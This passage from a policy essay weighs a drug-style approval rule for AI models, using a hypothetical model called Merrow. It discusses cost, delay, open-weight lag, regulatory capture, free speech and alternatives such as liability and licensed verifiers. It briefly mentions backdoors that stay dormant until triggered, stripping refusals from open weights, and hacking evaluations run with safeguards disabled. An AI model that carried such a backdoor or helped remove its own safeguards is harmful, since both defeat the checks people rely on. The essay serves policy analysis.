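Ordinary testing would probably miss a backdoor like this, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise users to check a file's cryptographic signature before testing the model's behaviour. A hospital could use the signature to confirm that its copy of Merrow is the approved one, much as it would check the seal on a drug bottle, but the signature would not stop anyone who wanted the altered version.

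A workable rule would probably split the burden of proof. Merrow's developer would have to strip out the model's refusals and train it further in hacking, as an attacker could, then show that even this version gave amateurs little help. The maker of the chest-pain adviser would check the signature and prove its own medical claims. Someone could still add a dangerous ability that the developer's testers had not thought to try.

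### What could a small developer afford?

A trial with 1,500 people in each group, on the eight-week schedule that Hong and colleagues used, would take up to 468,000 hours of participants' time. At $20 an hour, wages alone could exceed $9 million. A university that gives its weights away has no sales from which to recover that cost, as a drug company does. The spending thresholds in the pending bills would exempt most universities, whereas drug law makes no general exception for small sponsors.

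A cheaper route could follow the rules for generic drugs. The maker of a generic shows that its copy has the same active ingredient and reaches the bloodstream in the same way, and then relies on the trials of the original. A university could similarly show that its small model does no better on dangerous tasks than a model the regulator has already approved. To compare hacking ability, it could use a test like AISI's simulated company network, which AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. One run costs an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the computing for ten runs with each would cost under $500, not counting staff or the work of building the simulation.

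The comparison with generics is imperfect because two models with equal scores can behave quite differently, especially if one has lost its protections, whereas two pills with the same ingredient and the same blood levels should have the same effect. A much lower score is better evidence of safety than an equal one. If the university's model cannot carry out the early steps of an attack that the approved model completes, a human trial would probably add little. Test scores are a weaker substitute for a human trial in biology, where strong scores on written tests did not predict what novices achieved in the laboratory.

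### A baseline that moves

The best open models trail the best closed ones by months. Estimates of the lag vary with the test and the date.

| What the test measured | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
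| General ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |

These figures do not show a steady narrowing, since AISI's fell while Epoch AI's general lag grew slightly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, on its ability to turn known browser flaws into attacks. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

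A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes, among other caveats, that the testers disabled the models' safeguards and that the network had no defenders. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models trail by four to seven months, one would match it between January and April 2027, though AISI cautions that past lags do not show whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

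A refusal prevents harm only until someone else publishes an equally capable model. Suppose publishing Merrow's weights would add $10 million a month in expected harm until then. If the other model came out after five months, keeping Merrow's weights private would avoid $50 million in expected harm. Copies of Merrow would last indefinitely, but they would add no further risk once the other model was available.

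A five-month lag may still be worth having. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. If every developer could justify publishing a model by arguing that another would do so anyway, the lag would shrink and defenders would lose that time. Refusing a release is therefore worth more if the rule also applies to the developer's rivals.

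### Models from outside the rule

Many of those rivals are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models. The FDA can protect American patients without China's help because a drug can harm only the patients who take it. But someone abroad can download a model that no American regulator has seen and use it to attack an American town's water supply.

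US policy is currently least demanding for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that open-weight models made by American companies were exempt from the government's voluntary review. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only after it was public, and judged it probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, though well below the strongest closed American models. A poor result would have warned defenders but could not have removed the copies already in circulation.

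Officials have considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models but have stopped short of restricting those models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes getting American companies to compete. Under its proposal, labs could cooperate on security without breaking antitrust law if they agreed to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. A model that failed would stay private, much as an unproven drug stays off the market, but these terms would apply only to labs that wanted the legal protection.

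A law could also cover companies that run open models for others. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and says it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers based in the United States. Congress could bar those providers from offering any model that had not passed a review, and most businesses would probably comply. But the ban would not stop an attacker from running the same weights on his own machines.

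## What would an approval rule for AI cost, and whom would it favour?

If AI developers needed a regulator's approval before releasing a model, users would wait longer for new models and developers would have to pay for the evidence it required. Critics say the largest companies would cope with this best, and that officials could reject models from companies they disliked. Supporters say the alternative is to test models on the public, including people who never chose to use them.

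### The case for proof before release

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research that led to today's AI, has warned of its dangers since he left Google in 2023. In October 2026 he said on a podcast that AI companies should have to convince a regulator before releasing a product, as drug makers do. He said convincing the FDA costs about $1 billion and called such a process "the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

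Hinton later told the *Guardian* that developers should supply "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm. *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, in Tom's Guide, also quotes him as saying that thalidomide showed the mistake of "releasing and then suing". That sequence describes West Germany better than the United States, where most of the harm came from Merrell's experimental tablets.

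Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, had made the same comparison on 6 May. He said the administration was studying an order under which models that could create security weaknesses would be released only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026).

Others in the White House quickly distanced themselves from the idea. The same day, Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, wrote that the administration was not "in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that Chinese models would soon have advanced hacking abilities and that the United States should strengthen its own systems, Tech Policy Press reported. An early draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, according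 to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying he did not want to weaken the US position against China. The order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days and left the review voluntary.

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, still wants Congress to make the review compulsory. Its August memo, *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), argues that a developer can leave a voluntary scheme at any time, and that a model that fails its review should stay off the market. But Merrow's trial, with three break-ins against one, would not give a clear pass or fail, and Sexton does not say who should lose when the result is unclear.

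The government's small testing budget is also a practical reason to make developers pay for the evidence. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has a budget of $15 million. The AI policy specialist Neil Chilson counted six model releases in one three-month period, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. At that rate, CAISI could spend about $625,000 on each model if it did nothing else. Wages alone for a trial large enough to settle whether AI helps novices in a laboratory could exceed $9 million.

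Developers also know their models best, as drug sponsors know their drugs. They may know less about attackers, though, and Sexton wants intelligence agencies involved because some of what is known about them is classified. This is a reason to divide the burden of production, but it does not settle who should lose when the evidence is inconclusive.

### How long would users wait?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, points out that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. A general-purpose model also has uses in every industry, so delaying one would hold up hospitals, programmers and drug researchers at once.

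The comparison exaggerates the wait, because the FDA's review takes only a small part of those years. Much of the rest is spent on discovery and on trials, some of which companies would run anyway. For Merrow, an eight-week trial with volunteers followed by a sixty-day review would take about four months, which is still a long time if a better model arrives every six months.

If the same rule applied to every developer, the next model would wait too, so Merrow would not be obsolete when it came out, but users would always be a few months behind. Suppose each generation of models is worth $1 billion a month more to users than the last. A three-month wait would then cost them $3 billion per generation. To be worthwhile, the review would have to prevent at least that much expected harm, for example by taking three percentage points off the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion in damage.

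People who disagree about approval often disagree about the chance of such an attack. If it was only one in a thousand to begin with, even a perfect review would save $100 million, far less than it cost. Hinton puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Financial Express. He says this is a personal estimate, not based on detailed analysis, but for anyone who shares it, a few months' delay is a small sacrifice.

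The drug lag shows that waiting can kill people, and that officials get less blame for a delay than for a bad approval. But patients waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, while people waiting for Merrow can keep using the previous model, so the drug lag overstates what most users would lose by waiting. The comparison fits better where a new model can do something no earlier one could, such as finding a weakness in a hospital's network before an attacker does.

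Sexton proposes letting trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first. The Lawfare article warns that choosing those defenders would also let officials favour some organisations over others, especially if the test that decides which models are covered is secret. It still considers the risk worth taking.

### Large companies and small ones

Evidence costs roughly the same whoever produces it. If an application for a model like Merrow cost $50 million, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and a company with $200 million would spend 25%. In Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي*, the technology analyst Alan El Kareh answers Hinton by warning that a billion-dollar process would drive out start-ups and leave the market to a few rich companies.

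Most proposals would exempt start-ups. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covers only developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would not cover a company that builds a chest-pain adviser on another developer's model.

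A spending threshold could discourage companies from growing past it. A $50 million application would equal half the yearly training budget of a developer that had just reached ARI's threshold, so a company nearing it might stop growing or sell itself to a larger rival. Requirements that rise in steps with a company's size, as in the FRONTIER Act, would reduce this problem.

Drug law has had similar effects. Small companies discover many new medicines but often license them to large companies, or sell themselves, before the expensive final trials. Congress lets a small company request a fee waiver for its first application, but this helps little because the trials cost far more than the fee. Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law also raised drug prices slightly by reducing competition. So the critics are probably right that a full approval rule would favour incumbents among the companies it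 covered.

The largest developers may also support a measure because it requires little of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the June order "gets the balance right", and a Google executive called it an important step forward, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). The order let them refuse the review, so their praise does not suggest that they would welcome an approval rule, which could stop them from releasing a model.

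### Would the regulator depend on the companies?

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) predicts that a regulator with the power to approve models would be captured, meaning it would come to serve the companies it oversees. Capture is more likely than usual in AI because the people who best understand a frontier model mostly work for its developer or a competitor. A regulator would have to hire from these companies or trust much of what they told it.

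The main remedy is to pay for independent expertise. Sexton wants CAISI's budget raised to at least $100 million a year. Companies could cover this through fees, as drug sponsors do at the FDA, but then the regulator would depend on their money. That danger is limited at the FDA because a sponsor cannot take its application, or its fee, to a more lenient agency.

Henry Welch of the FDA received magazine income from drug companies before the agency had to approve every new drug. The FDA's weaker powers therefore did not prevent regulatory capture, but requiring approval makes an official's favour more valuable to companies.

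Some critics say the FDA is captured by industry and approves products too easily, while others say it fears blame and refuses or delays too many. Both problems could arise in AI regulation if reviewers trusted the large developers they dealt with every month and were cautious about newcomers. Publishing the reasons for each decision would help outsiders notice such a pattern.

### The power to refuse

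Londoño worries mainly that a government with the power to refuse a model could use that power to punish its maker for political reasons. AI models write essays and answer political questions, so an official might have more reason to interfere with them than with a painkiller.

He and Sexton both draw on the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which followed a tip from another company to officials. The controls covered foreign nationals even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for everyone, and Fable returned some weeks later after private talks. Sexton complains that the government never explained what had made the model safe, and that it treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar, very differently. He asks whether Anthropic was being punished for its earlier quarrel with the Pentagon.

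The evidence of retaliation is circumstantial. According to Londoño, OpenAI also delayed a model after a reported White House request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. But the government has published neither a standard nor its reasons, so nobody outside it can rule out retaliation.

Both writers conclude from this that Congress should write rules, though they want different ones. Londoño considers FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" for AI. Yet he concedes that it requires technical grounds, allows appeals and is subject to congressional oversight, and he finds none of these in the White House's informal approach. He sees that approach as a disguised licensing scheme that may be worse than an open one.

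Formal procedures did not keep politics out of drug approval. In 2011 the FDA was ready to let girls of any age buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. In 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, called her decision politically motivated and ordered the government to lift the restriction. Without a written standard, he would have had little basis for ruling against her. But the drug stayed restricted for about eighteen months. If an AI developer had to wait that long to win its case, most of its model's useful life would have passed, so an approval rule for AI would need appeals decided within days or weeks.

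### Is a model speech?

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compares approval of tools that generate speech to an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak or publish.

American courts distrust such rules but have not banned every kind of advance review. Maryland once required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had shown a film without submitting it, but it did not forbid states to review films in advance. It held that the censor had the burden of proving that a film lacked constitutional protection, and had to license the film or go to court within a short fixed time. The court then had to decide promptly.

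If judges applied those conditions to AI models, Congress could require a brief wait before release but could not put the burden of persuasion on the company, as the 1962 law did. An inconclusive trial like Merrow's would count against the regulator. A company that heard nothing by the deadline could release its model, as drug makers could under the 1938 law.

Supporters of approval can reply that testing whether Merrow helps amateurs break into a water plant concerns what people can do with the model, not its opinions. Courts have sometimes accepted this distinction for software. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against publishing it because the order targeted what the program did.

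This reply works better for some dangers than for others. ARI's plan would make developers address hacking, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", including large influence operations. A regulator that refused Merrow because it was too persuasive would be judging what the model told people, and much more likely to lose in court.

Most of the drug record does not bear on how an approval rule would affect speech, because a pill is not speech. The nearest precedents concern health information. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA for years stopped companies from giving customers health results from a saliva test, although they could report ancestry from the same sample. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not reject health claims for dietary supplements for lack of significant scientific agreement without first considering whether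 a disclaimer would be enough. A disclaimer may protect shoppers from exaggerated claims, but it would not stop someone who wanted to use an AI model to attack a water plant.

### Countries without the rule

El Kareh argues that a model held up for review would reach the public out of date and unable to compete with models from countries that impose no such limits. Sacks and Trump had similar fears about China.

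A rule about sales can apply to foreign companies too. British drug makers had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America, and a Chinese developer could face the same condition. After 1962, American companies launched more of their drugs in Britain first, but they kept applying to the FDA because the American market was too large to give up. Copies of open-weight models would still cross the border in a way that drugs could not.

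Drug companies compete for customers, but countries also want AI for their armies and intelligence services. A rule that covered only public release would still let the government use Merrow during review and let the developer use it to build its next model. That would protect the country's lead but would not address harm that can happen inside a company before release. ARI's plan also covers internal use, so it would slow American developers more.

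According to *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. If every country with frontier developers took part, none would gain by releasing untested models. Until then, each government has to decide how much of its lead it would give up for better evidence.

### Other ways to divide the burden

Anyone who rejects an approval rule still has to say who should find out whether Merrow is dangerous, and what happens if nobody can. The main alternatives differ on these questions.

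| Arrangement | Who must prove what before release | Who must prove what afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-style approval | The developer, that the model is safe | The developer, if new evidence raises doubts |
| Liability | Nobody | The injured person, that the model caused the harm |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | The developer, to an insurer's satisfaction | The injured person |
| Aircraft-style certification | The developer, that the model meets each listed requirement | The regulator, that the model is unsafe |
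| Industry-funded body like FINRA | The company, that it is fit to join | The body, that a member broke its rules |
| Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act | Nobody | The government, that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| ARI's plan | The developer, that its safety plan meets federal standards | The government, that severe harm is present or imminent |

Under liability alone, Merrow goes on sale at once and its developer pays for any harm it causes. This avoids delay and political refusals. But a town whose water plant was attacked would have to show that the attacker used Merrow and would have failed without it. The developer might also be unable to pay. If an attack did $100 billion of damage and the developer was worth $5 billion, the developer would have reason to guard against only a twentieth of the loss.

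El Kareh would therefore make companies buy cover from independent insurers, who would assess each model's safety. If a developer cannot release Merrow without a policy, it bears the burden of convincing an insurer before release, and the insurer can refuse when the evidence is inconclusive. This is premarket approval by a private company, and it can work, since insurers' refusal to cover ephedra helped shrink its market before the FDA's ban. But insurers set prices from past losses, and nobody has records of AI catastrophes. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents at nuclear power plants, so in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability.

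**Aircraft-style certification.** Under the list of agreed requirements in *Certified Safe*, the developer bears the burden of persuasion, as in drug law, but knows in advance what it has to prove. Aviation also shows the risk of relying on a company's own experts. The FAA lets authorised employees of a manufacturer do much of the checking on the agency's behalf. Boeing's employees did so for the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019 after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down.

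The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers pay for it, and most must join if they want to deal with the public. To join, a new firm has to show that it meets FINRA's standards. After that, FINRA can punish the firm only if it proves that the firm broke a rule.

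An AI version of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, could pay salaries closer to the industry's and update its rules faster than Congress can change the law. But a developer that had proved itself competent could release Merrow without proving anything about the model itself. Members could also gain too much influence over the regulator. Bernard Madoff, who ran one of the largest frauds in history, had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor.

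Licensed private verifiers would add expertise without a large new agency, and Sexton thinks they might be harder for a White House to control. But he warns that they could become rubber stamps because developers pay them. He also objects that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it.

ARI would add private verifiers only later, because it sees no healthy market for them yet. Government examiners would do all the work at first. Each developer would then choose one accredited verifier for each type of risk, to work alongside the government examiners. In the last stage, the government would assign a second verifier, and its own examiners would still do part of the work. A developer could pick a lenient verifier but would not control the second one. If the chosen verifier missed half of all serious faults and the assigned one missed a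 fifth, only one fault in ten would get past both, provided they did not rely on the same flawed tests.

ARI's plan does not require approval for each model. The government could order an emergency halt, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. But in an ordinary dispute over whether a safeguard is good enough, the developer would have to stop development or deployment until the dispute was settled. Merrow could go on sale if examiners raised no objection. If they doubted Merrow's filters, its developer would lose time while the evidence was inconclusive, as a drug's sponsor does.
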